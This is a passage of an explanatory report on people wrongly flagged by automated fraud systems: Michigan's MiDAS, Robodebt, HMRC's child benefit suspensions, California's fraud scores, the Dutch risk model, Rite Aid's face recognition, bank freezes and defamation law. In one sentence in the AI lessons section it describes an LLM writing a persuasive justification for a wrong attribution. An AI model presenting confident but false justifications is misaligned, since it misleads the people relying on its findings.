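| Netherlands, childcare benefit, from 2013 | Learned model, alongside other investigations | Manual check, often followed by a stop and a demand for full repayment | Unknown for the model |

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide that people had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants, a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed "logic trees", fixed rules supplied by the agency.

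MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. MiDAS had no way to judge intent, but if the claimant didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 for people who used paper mail, it treated them as having knowingly deceived the agency. Some answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional.

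The agency didn't warn people on the questionnaire that not responding would count as fraud, although CSG, a consulting firm, had advised it to make this clearer. CSG had also suggested that examiners review the system's decisions, but an examiner who disagreed with the system would have needed a manager's approval, so confirming a finding would still have been easier than clearing someone.

When the agency decided that a claimant had committed fraud, it demanded the overpaid money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency took the money from their tax refunds and then from their wages.

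The agency charged Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She had deleted some of its emails because she no longer claimed benefits. Another plaintiff had moved, and the agency sent the questionnaire to her old address. It took $5,983.71 from her refunds and wages between 2014 and 2016, and she says she didn't learn of the findings until 2017. She admits misreporting her wages but says it was a mistake. Government Technology reported that MiDAS also processed old cases, some from 2007, so missed messages were predictable.

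Many of the mismatches arose because the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claim unemployment benefit by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging made it look as though they had earned about $460 in each of those seven weeks.

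The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging. By May 2017, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 cases and overturned 6,872 of them, and averaging accounted for 72% of those reversals, according to the state's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

#### How many findings were wrong?

The best-known figure, 93%, comes from a review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the result of the full review, which covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed.

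| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency therefore reversed about 44,000 findings. Investigators seem to have caught many errors, though they may also have received different kinds of cases. Even so, nearly half of the findings they handled were wrong.

According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at detecting overpayments but very bad at detecting fraud, and it wrongly labeled a huge number of people as having intended to cheat. Some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proven innocence, because the agency reversed cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers didn't.

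In February 2016, Michigan's state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to all fraud findings.

The agency defended itself publicly by saying it had to stay vigilant against fraud while paying people what they were due. It also had a financial interest in fraud findings. Michigan Public reported that a state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. That doesn't prove the agency made accusations to raise money, but wrong findings did bring in revenue until somebody challenged them.

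The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer. After the review, the agency set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A court did not approve a $20 million compensation settlement until January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, say that more than 3,000 people will share it, an average of less than $6,700 each before any legal costs. Many others got nothing from it because a 2019 court ruling had reduced the number who were eligible.

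### The same arithmetic in Australia

Australia made the averaging mistake on a larger scale with a scheme known as Robodebt. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while on welfare. If the average was higher, the government claimed that the person owed money and left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. People with irregular work could get a debt notice even if they had reported every fortnight correctly.

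The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover overpayments and save money. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government cancelled the debts and repaid the money. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

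### Britain stopped the money first

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but some don't tell HMRC. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, compared a list of claimants with airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

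HMRC says that its staff, not a computer, decided to open each enquiry and stop each payment. But the staff relied on poor travel data. It recorded what airlines knew before departure, so a parent who missed a flight appeared to have left the country. A parent who flew out and came home by ferry, or across the land border from Ireland, appeared never to have returned.

The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family that HMRC flagged after their child had a seizure at the departure gate. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that a father lost his payments over a five-day holiday in Vienna, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow.

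HMRC knew the Home Office's data had weaknesses. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records and dropped claimants who still seemed to be working in Britain. They then opened 3,656 enquiries and found the claimant ineligible in 61% of them. But these staff weren't available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, and HMRC thought the check too difficult for temporary staff, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun.

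By October, HMRC had stopped payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% as eligible and 38% as ineligible, and the rest of the cases were still open. A simpler check against HMRC's own payroll records, reintroduced the previous autumn, cleared 5,327 people by itself, more than a third of those whose payments were wrongly stopped. HMRC could have avoided stopping these people's payments by running that check first.

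The 59% may be slightly too high, because HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and some may not have told the truth. But HMRC also ended payments to people who didn't reply, and some of them may have been eligible. According to The Detail, about 14% of the claimants HMRC judged ineligible in the pilot later won on appeal.

The errors became public because The Detail and the Guardian investigated complaints from families. HMRC first reported that it had confirmed 3,673 claimants as eligible, about 15% of the total. In January 2026 it told a parliamentary committee that at least 71% of the suspensions were wrong. In March it cut the figure to about 60%, saying it had underestimated how well its checks worked.

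Early counts can mislead in either direction because innocent people's cases often close sooner. By the end of December, HMRC had closed 93% of the cases it eventually decided in claimants' favour but only 10% of those it decided against them. A count of closed cases at that point would have suggested that more than nine in ten flags were wrong.

#### The cost to families and HMRC's defence

At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets about £45 a week in child benefit. Travellers to most of Europe had to fill in a 14-page form with 73 questions, and HMRC answered more than 22,500 calls. HMRC restored and backdated payments to eligible claimants, but it couldn't tell the auditors how long this took on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

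HMRC points to the low number of complaints and payouts, but people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation. The total may therefore reflect who applied more than how many suffered. Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible families. MPs called HMRC's approach "cavalier", and the head of HMRC apologised, according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*.

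The case for the scheme is still strong. HMRC estimates that fraud and error in child benefit cost £270 million in 2024–25, and that the first rollout saved £60 million. It had expected the wider programme to save about £14 for every pound spent, while the government usually asks for £3. HMRC also argues that the alternative of regularly asking every family to prove its eligibility would burden far more people.

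But HMRC could have made these savings without stopping payments first. Since March 2026 it has written to claimants and given them a month to reply before suspending anything. It has also restored the early payroll check, added ferry and rail data, and started with only 50 new cases a week. A wrong letter harms an honest family much less than a missing payment, so under the threshold formula a match that is right 38% of the time can justify a letter even if it can't justify a suspension.

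### California's fraud scores

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) faced a real wave of fraud after the US government extended unemployment benefits to self-employed people in 2020. EDD couldn't check their claims against employers' payroll records, and criminals used stolen identities to claim the money. Some other states had more claims that year than workers, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

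In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters company, to examine nearly 10 million existing claims. According to EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment*, Pondera's software gives each claimant a risk score and uses rules to raise alerts, for instance when claimants share a home, IP or email address. *Screening and Scoring Spotlight*, by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that the company's scoring product also draws on data brokers, social media and credit agencies.

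These descriptions don't make clear whether any part of the score came from a learned model. EDD lacked full access to the vendor's algorithms and rules, some of which were proprietary. An agency without that access can't fully explain to a claimant why it stopped a payment.

EDD stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without warning. To get paid again, people had to prove their identity through ID.me, a private verification service. At least 600,000 did so, which means at most about 45% of the flags were correct. In a complaint about the vendor, EPIC (2024) gives the tool's "accuracy" as 46%, but this is an upper limit on precision, the share of flags that were correct. Accuracy is measured over all 10 million claims and could be as high as 94%.

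Probably well below 45% of the flagged claims were fraudulent, because many of the people who never verified their identity may also have been honest. By February 2021, 409,000 people had verified, about 454,000 had never opened the email telling them to, and 71,000 had given up or failed, according to Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. EDD classed only 67,000 claims, about 6% of those flagged, as known or suspected fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many claimants had already used up their benefits and had little reason to respond.

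Even a precision of 6% would be much better than the earlier manual checks achieved. A team appointed by the governor found that EDD's staff caught one fraudulent claim for every 500 they picked out for closer review. But the two groups of claims were different, so this doesn't show that the software was 30 times better than people.

The stop left honest claimants without payments for weeks during the pandemic. One woman told LAist that she had gone six weeks without money and borrowed from family and friends. The California State Auditor found that EDD, in a separate measure, had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards without a plan for unfreezing only those of legitimate claimants.

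EDD defends the tool by saying it prevented $6.1 billion of fraud in 2020, $4.4 billion in 2021 and $126 million in 2022. These figures are hard to accept as they stand. EDD attributes 703,378 prevented claims to the tool in 2020, although it only began using the tool that December. The Legislative Analyst's Office also criticises EDD for counting claims for ordinary state benefits as fraudulent when the claimant just hadn't confirmed their identity. If the tool's totals were calculated the same way, they include some claims that honest people gave up on.

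The office advised the legislature to reject further contracts for the software, because identity checks now did much of the same work. EDD kept the software but adjusted it in January 2022 to affect fewer legitimate claimants. The agency still uses it to screen new claims, according to California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report*.

### The Dutch risk model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they couldn't see what had raised the scores, so they had to look for a problem without knowing whether there was one.

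The model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. A model that treats foreign nationality as a sign of risk sends more foreign parents for checking. Any mistakes officials then find among those parents can seem to confirm the higher risk, even if unchecked Dutch parents made just as many.

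The score only selected people for checking, and most of the harm came from what officials did next. If officials found a missing signature, or a parent who hadn't paid a small part of the childcare bill, they could demand the whole year's benefit back. Debts often reached tens of thousands of euros, and officials refused repayment plans to many parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

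The tax authority also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. Tens of thousands of parents have since qualified for compensation, but this total can't show how often the model was wrong, because it includes parents caught in these other investigations as well as those the model selected.

The tax authority was under strong political pressure to be strict. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that gangs were claiming benefits for people from Bulgaria who didn't live in the Netherlands. Parents' lawyers, journalists and two members of parliament exposed the harm to innocent families after years of work. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each affected parent at least €30,000.

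### Which lessons apply to AI?

Machine-learning models are spreading to other programmes, although Amsterdam abandoned one for welfare applications after testing it. In 2025 the US government launched a research challenge to develop models that detect unusual claims in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, according to Analysis Group's *How Courts May Interpret Data-Driven Healthcare Fraud Suits* (2025). The challenge doesn't yet provide evidence about wrongly accused patients or doctors.

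The error rates in Michigan and Britain don't predict how often such models will be wrong. Those rates came from particular mistakes, such as averaging wages and treating a flight booking as a journey, which a good learned model might avoid. An LLM could also read a claimant's letter explaining an honest mistake, which MiDAS couldn't do, but it could write a persuasive justification for a wrong finding, as Rani and Shukla's system did when it blamed the wrong hackers.

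What happens after a flag matters just as much when AI does the flagging. A better detector would have sent fewer people into Michigan's process, but the process would still have treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. A family whose payment is stopped has the same bills whether the flag came from a list of flights or a neural network.

Old mistakes can also pass into new fraud models, which usually learn from past cases labelled as fraudulent or honest. If Michigan had trained a model in 2015 on the findings that MiDAS made alone, about 85% of its examples of fraud would have been wrong, judging by the later review. The model might have learned to flag people with irregular work or an old address. It would have looked accurate when tested against the agency's own records, just as an attribution model scores well when it repeats a security firm's mistake.

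Errors may be harder to undo with a learned model. Once Michigan's agency understood that averaging was wrong, it knew which kind of case to reverse, and HMRC could restore thousands of payments with a single payroll check. A learned model combines many features, so its wrong flags may have no common cause that would let an agency find all the victims at once. The agency might have to reopen every case individually, and its staff, like the Dutch officials, might not know why the model had flagged any of them.

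## What happened to people wrongly flagged by banks, shops and credit agencies?

Most public evidence about wrong flags by private companies comes from lawsuits and regulators, so it overrepresents the worst cases. Several of these cases show whether the error lay in the model, the data, the rule for what counts as a match, or how people responded to the flag.

### A name like a terrorist's

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people Americans may not do business with, such as terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, one of the three big US credit agencies, offered a product that put a "potential match" alert on the credit file of anyone whose name matched one on the list, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Decision TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) explains. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged people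 even when their date of birth ruled them out.

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership told him he couldn't buy on credit because he was on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). His name was only similar to one on the list, and the dealership treated an alert that said "potential" as fact. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) adds that the episode embarrassed him in front of his family and led him to cancel a holiday.

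The errors came from matching people by name alone. Hundreds of Americans may share a name with a listed person who has never been to the United States. If 200 of them have credit files, all 200 alerts are wrong. Comparing dates of birth would clear nearly all of those alerts.

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had such alerts in their files. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four. Courthouse News quotes the majority as reasoning that the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to third parties had suffered a concrete injury. The other 6,332, or 77%, had misleading alerts in their files but could not sue in federal court. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, based his argument on the historical treatment of violations of private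 legal rights.

The majority's distinction makes some sense, because an alert that nobody reads can't lead a lender to refuse a loan. But the two sides had agreed only that TransUnion sent no reports on those 6,332 people to potential creditors between January and July 2011, and a lender could have asked for one later.

No other class member submitted evidence of harm like Ramirez's. His case may have been unusually bad, or others may never have learned why a lender turned them down.

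### Rite Aid's watchlist

From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company and announced a settlement. No court tested the allegations, but many of them come from Rite Aid's own records.

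Rite Aid store staff built the watchlist from security camera footage, phone snapshots and photographs of identity cards. According to the FTC (2023), the company told them to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Many of the photos were blurred or badly lit.

Cameras then compared shoppers' faces with the list. When the software's confidence score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

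The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that barely passed. They were supposed to check a match by calling out the person's name, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave because of a nameless entry.

Some photos set off alerts across the country. The FTC describes three that Rite Aid kept on the list anyway:

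| Where staff added the photo | Alerts up to July 2020 | Where the alerts occurred | What staff recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, May 2020 | Over 1,000 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | Outcomes for under 3%, all "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds | Over half in or near New York, under 10% in or near Seattle | Few outcomes, over three quarters "Bad Match" |
| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds | Mostly Detroit, New York and Philadelphia | Few outcomes, over 100 "Bad Match" |

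The Bronx photo produced nearly 5% of all the chain's alerts in that period, so the total must have been above 20,000. Removing any photo after its first few bad matches would have prevented many wrong alerts, even with the same software.

Store employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another store, they called the police on a Black woman and asked her to leave, although colleagues described the photo she had supposedly matched as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". Other shoppers left without medicines they needed. When the instruction in an alert was only to observe a customer or offer help, staff more often recorded asking the person to leave than observing them.

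About 20% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were not the largest group, but those areas had about 60% of the stores with face recognition. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores.

The data, the match rule and the staff all contributed to these errors. It is unclear how much the model contributed, because Rite Aid never tested it and the first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of the alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. They recorded thousands of false matches among the rest, but the records are too incomplete to calculate the system's precision.

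Rite Aid described its face recognition system as a "pilot program" in a "limited" number of stores and said it had ended the program more than three years earlier, according to The Record. Under the settlement, it may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years and must delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC also required it to notify people whenever it acts against them because of such a system, and to answer their complaints in writing.

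### Jailed over the photo on a fake ID

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited.

In April and May 2025, fraudsters targeted home equity credit lines at banks in and around Fargo. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case, in which a woman had used a fake ID, and ran its photo through face recognition software. *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (Janos, 2026) identifies the software as Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures, many scraped from the internet. According to Lipps's legal complaint, summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), the software picked out her social media photo as a potential lead.

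West Fargo's police shared the lead with Fargo's detectives but charged nobody, because they thought they didn't have enough evidence. Fargo's police sought a warrant for Lipps's arrest, and a judge issued one.

Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later explained that part of the mistake was his detectives' wrong assumption that West Fargo had also run the surveillance photos of the woman in the bank, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Zibolski says in WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* that they also assumed the fake ID was the one used in their own case on 9 May.

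The software may have worked correctly. A forger can put anybody's picture on a fake ID. If this one carried a picture of Lipps, the match was right, but it didn't show that she had used the card. If it showed someone else, the software had found a lookalike, which is common in searches of billions of faces. In either case, the decisive error came after the match, when police assumed the face on a forged ID was the thief's.

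Ordinary checks could have exposed the error. Lipps alleges that the woman on the surveillance video had a different build, facial features and tattoos. Her lawyers say officers knew she lived in Tennessee but apparently never checked whether she had been in North Dakota, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). The prosecutor's office also reviewed the case, but this didn't expose the error because nobody asked where she had been.

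Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) gives the police timeline. Officers in Tennessee arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025, and she reached the jail in Fargo's county on 30 October. A court set bail at $100,000, which she couldn't pay. Fargo's police say they didn't know until 5 December that she was in the local jail. On 12 December her lawyer told them about her alibi, based on bank records that placed her in Tennessee. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 23 December, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest.

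The match may not account for all of that time. According to her own complaint, Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. But the 55 days in North Dakota were entirely due to the fraud charges. By the time she got out, she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

Zibolski first defended the investigation, saying there were "a number of checks and balances". A week later he admitted errors and apologised to the community, though not to Lipps. On 25 March 2026 his department, the Fargo Police Department, adopted *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy under which a match is only a lead and can never be the sole basis for an arrest. Before a case goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence supports the match.

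The policy also bars detectives from using other police forces' face recognition systems. That rule would have kept this match out of the case, but an approved state or federal system can also return a lookalike. The requirement for independent evidence protects people better because it applies to matches from any system.

Prosecutors dismissed the charges "without prejudice", which means they can bring them again. On 15 September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective who had requested the warrant, asking for $10 million. The city declined to comment. Her lawyer said that nobody has formally retracted the suspicion, although her lawyers had asked for an admission that she had no part in the fraud (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

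### Frozen bank accounts

Unlike Lipps, bank customers often can't find out what the evidence against them is. Bank of America suddenly closed the account of Kyle Horn's precious-metals business in San Diego, with about $50,000 in it. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reported in October that Horn had been trying to get the money back for 18 months. Horn says the closure almost ruined the business. He is suing for the money and for protections for other customers.

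Horn's account of the harm doesn't show whether the cause was an error in a model, a rule or an employee's judgement, or whether the bank had a good reason. Dealers in precious metals are likely to attract false flags because they take large payments from strangers for goods that are easy to carry and resell, a pattern also found in money laundering.

Secrecy rules make such cases hard to resolve. American banks must report suspected money laundering to the Treasury, and federal law forbids them to tell the customer that a report exists. The law also gives banks some immunity from lawsuits over the reports. The ban covers the report itself, so a bank may still ask a customer what a particular payment was for. But its staff are safest saying as little as possible, so the customer doesn't know which payment to explain. Filing a report doesn't require a freeze, so the secrecy rules don't explain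 why a bank would keep the money for 18 months.

Customers who sue a bank for closing their account may still not find out why it did so. Bank of America closed an anonymous public figure's account after 34 years, and a federal judge dismissed his claim without his ever learning the reason, according to Courthouse News' *Mystery Man Can't Sue Bank of America for Closing His Account*.

Sometimes a customer can show that the money was genuine and still not get it. Moneywise describes a bakery whose Bank of America account was frozen after it deposited US Treasury cheques for pandemic tax credits. The owner said she had borrowed from relatives and drawn on her child's college savings. The tax authority reportedly told her that it had no flags on her account and had verified the cheques with the bank. If that is right, the main error was human, because bank staff had confirmation that the cheques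 were genuine and didn't act on it.

Bank staff can also turn a private flag into an open accusation. In FX News Group's *Bullion Trading takes JPMorgan Chase Bank to Court*, another metals dealer alleges that Chase repeatedly blocked or reversed its customers' transfers and told them the dealer was fraudulent or a scam. The dealer is seeking more than $500,000. Chase may have been trying to protect customers from the kind of scam that victims sue banks for missing, but warning customers about a named company can drive them away from it even if the bank never publishes the warning.

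Customers have a better chance of proving a mistake when a bank treats many people the same way. In litigation over pandemic benefit cards, a court has certified a class of all Bank of America prepaid cardholders whose accounts the bank froze between 28 September 2020 and 17 March 2021, according to Law360's *BofA Still Can't Block Exec Depositions In COVID Fraud MDL* (2025). Lawyers for such a group, which Horn does not have, can ask about one policy instead of thousands of separate suspicions.

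#### How often are banks wrong?

Banks, shops and credit agencies publish few figures on what happened to people they wrongly flagged. According to a Senate Banking Committee memo, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, received 8,056 complaints over three years about banks improperly closing accounts, and another 3,899 from people who couldn't open one. The memo suggests that the problem could affect millions of people, because few of those affected complain. That is possible, but the complaints don't show how many closures were mistakes, and some may have come from real fraudsters.

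Figures on explanations are just as limited. BFM.ru's *Исследование* ("Study", August 2026) reported that banks in Russia gave customers no reason for a block in 20% of cases. The researchers proposed requiring banks to label blocks decided by AI. Such a label would help researchers more than customers, who would know that a machine had flagged them but still not why.

### Shared fraud databases

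A customer whose bank closes their account can usually try another bank, unless the first one has added their name to a shared database. The best-known one in Britain is the National Fraud Database, run by Cifas, a non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies. A member that believes someone has committed fraud can file a marker, which other members see when that person applies to them.

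A Cifas fraud marker normally stays on file for six years. People who have one may lose existing accounts and struggle to get a new account, a loan or a mobile phone contract. Cifas tells members not to refuse anyone because of a marker alone, but a bank with plenty of other applicants has little reason to investigate one applicant's marker in depth.

Cifas requires a member to have reasonable grounds to believe that fraud took place, and evidence strong enough to report to the police. The difficult cases usually depend on whether the person intended fraud. Suppose that a student sells a laptop online and the buyer pays with money stolen from a scam victim. The victim's bank traces the payment to the student, whose own bank closes the account and files a marker for handling stolen money. The data are correct, but the student's bank made a human error by not establishing whether the student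 knew the money was stolen.

Every other member then sees the first bank's conclusion, so three lenders may all refuse someone because of one investigation. Antivirus verdicts can have the same problem when vendors copy them from each other.

For businesses, the equivalent is Mastercard's MATCH list, formerly the Terminated Merchant File. Acquirers, the banks that process card payments for shops, add a business to the list after ending its contract for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Other acquirers check the list before accepting a new customer. An entry lasts five years and names the owners as well as the business, so starting a new company may not help.

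Mastercard doesn't check whether an entry is justified, and an acquirer has little to lose if it lists a former customer wrongly. The business generally has to persuade that acquirer to remove the entry. An online shop that can't accept cards may have to close. Other businesses pay higher fees to specialist processors, which often hold back part of the business's takings as security.

People can complain about Cifas markers to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell a bank to remove one. Its decisions show what kinds of mistakes banks make, but, as with Michigan's appeals, the share of complaints that succeed wouldn't show how many markers are wrong. Estimating the error rate would require re-examining the evidence behind a random sample of markers.

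## Can a wrongly accused company or person sue for defamation?

A British bank customer with a wrong fraud marker can complain to an ombudsman, but no such body oversees threat reports or blocklists, so a company that can't get a wrong entry removed may have to go to court. The usual claim is defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation. Most cases about security software are American, and US law generally requires a claimant to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

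| | Published threat report | "Malicious" label in a security product | Fraud score that stays inside a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | Likely, if it ties a company's own domain to an attack | Possible, depending on the wording and what users understand by it | Hard to show, because a score is an estimate |
| Publication | Yes | Yes, if users see the label | No |
| Fault | Did the researchers check the link before publishing? | Did the vendor have evidence, and did it look again after a complaint? | Courts rarely get this far |
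| Harm | The company must show that the report caused the blocks | Cancelled orders and refunds can show it | The customer often can't find out what caused the refusal |

Most defamation claims over internal scores fail because the score was never published, meaning that nobody outside the company was told about it. In the TransUnion case, about credit files that wrongly linked people to a terrorist list, the Supreme Court compared an alert that nobody outside the company had seen to an insulting letter left in a drawer. A bank does publish an accusation when it tells other people, as Chase allegedly did by telling customers that a metals dealer was a scam. If the accusation is in a credit file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act bars many defamation claims unless the company acted with malice or meant to do harm.

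The statement must also be about the claimant. A report that lists a company's own domain probably meets this requirement, but one that lists only an IP address the company shares with hundreds of others probably doesn't, even if blocking that address does just as much damage.

Ordinary people and companies normally have to show negligence, meaning the defendant took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Actual malice depends on what the publisher believed, so a firm that sincerely trusts bad evidence may be negligent without being reckless. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court turned down a case that sought to overturn the actual malice rule, according to the news site Techdirt.

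The law presumes harm from some very serious accusations. Liberty Justice Center's *First Amended Complaint* against Meta quotes a 1986 ruling in which a California appeal court called an accusation of crime perhaps the clearest example. But if the subject is of public concern, even a private claimant must generally prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages. California also allows only one year to sue, usually counted from publication, so a company that discovers a listing late may have lost its chance.

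### Is "malicious" a fact or an opinion?

A statement can be defamatory only if someone could prove it false. When the television presenter Rachel Maddow said on air that the channel One America News "really literally is paid Russian propaganda", the channel's owner sued. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit because the remark was opinion, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Herring Networks v. Rachel Maddow* (2020). Maddow had described to viewers the news article she was commenting on, so they could judge the exaggeration for themselves, although the words alone sound like a factual claim about money.

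Users of security software are in a different position, because they rely on the vendor to know things they can't check. The main case is *Enigma v. Malwarebytes*, between two companies that sell programs for removing malicious software. Malwarebytes' product labelled Enigma's programs as "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs", and quarantined them. Enigma's main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law on misleading commercial claims, and it also sued under New York law. False advertising, like defamation, requires a false statement of fact, so the judges had to decide whether the labels were statements of fact.

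| Year | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | District court | Dismissed, because a federal law protects filtering decisions |
| 2019 | Ninth Circuit | Revived, because that protection doesn't cover blocking meant to hurt a competitor |
| 2021 | District court | Dismissed, because the labels were opinions |
| 2023 | Ninth Circuit | Revived, because "malicious" and "threat" can be factual claims |
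| 2024 | District court | Refused to dismiss |

Malwarebytes (2021) announced a "full dismissal" on 28 September 2021, and *Malwarebytes Prevails in Closely Watched Lanham Act Case*, an undated page by the company's lawyers, Hueston Hennigan, describes the same dismissal. Both are out of date because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed the dismissal in 2023.

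In its 2023 ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that when a security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat" to a customer's computer, the claim is closer to a statement of objective fact. Experts can test whether a program steals data or damages a machine. Tushnet (2023) notes in *The fact/opinion divide* that the judges still treated "potentially unwanted program" as opinion. Whether a user wants a program is partly a matter of taste, and Malwarebytes had published the criteria it used.

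One of the three judges dissented and warned of a chilling effect, according to Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023). Security products judge huge numbers of programs every day, and a vendor that fears lawsuits might let a dangerous one through. But a vendor with good evidence can defend a label by proving it true. The ruling makes unsupported labels riskier, which seems right when the target is a competitor.

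On 6 June 2024, the Northern District of California let *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc* (2024) continue. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, explains that Enigma alleged hundreds of complaints from its users, some of whom took the labels "malicious" and "threat" to mean that its products were malware, and that some users cancelled orders or asked for refunds. Malwarebytes argued that it had disclosed its definitions of both terms. The judge held that this wasn't enough to end the case at that stage, but didn't decide whether the labels were true.

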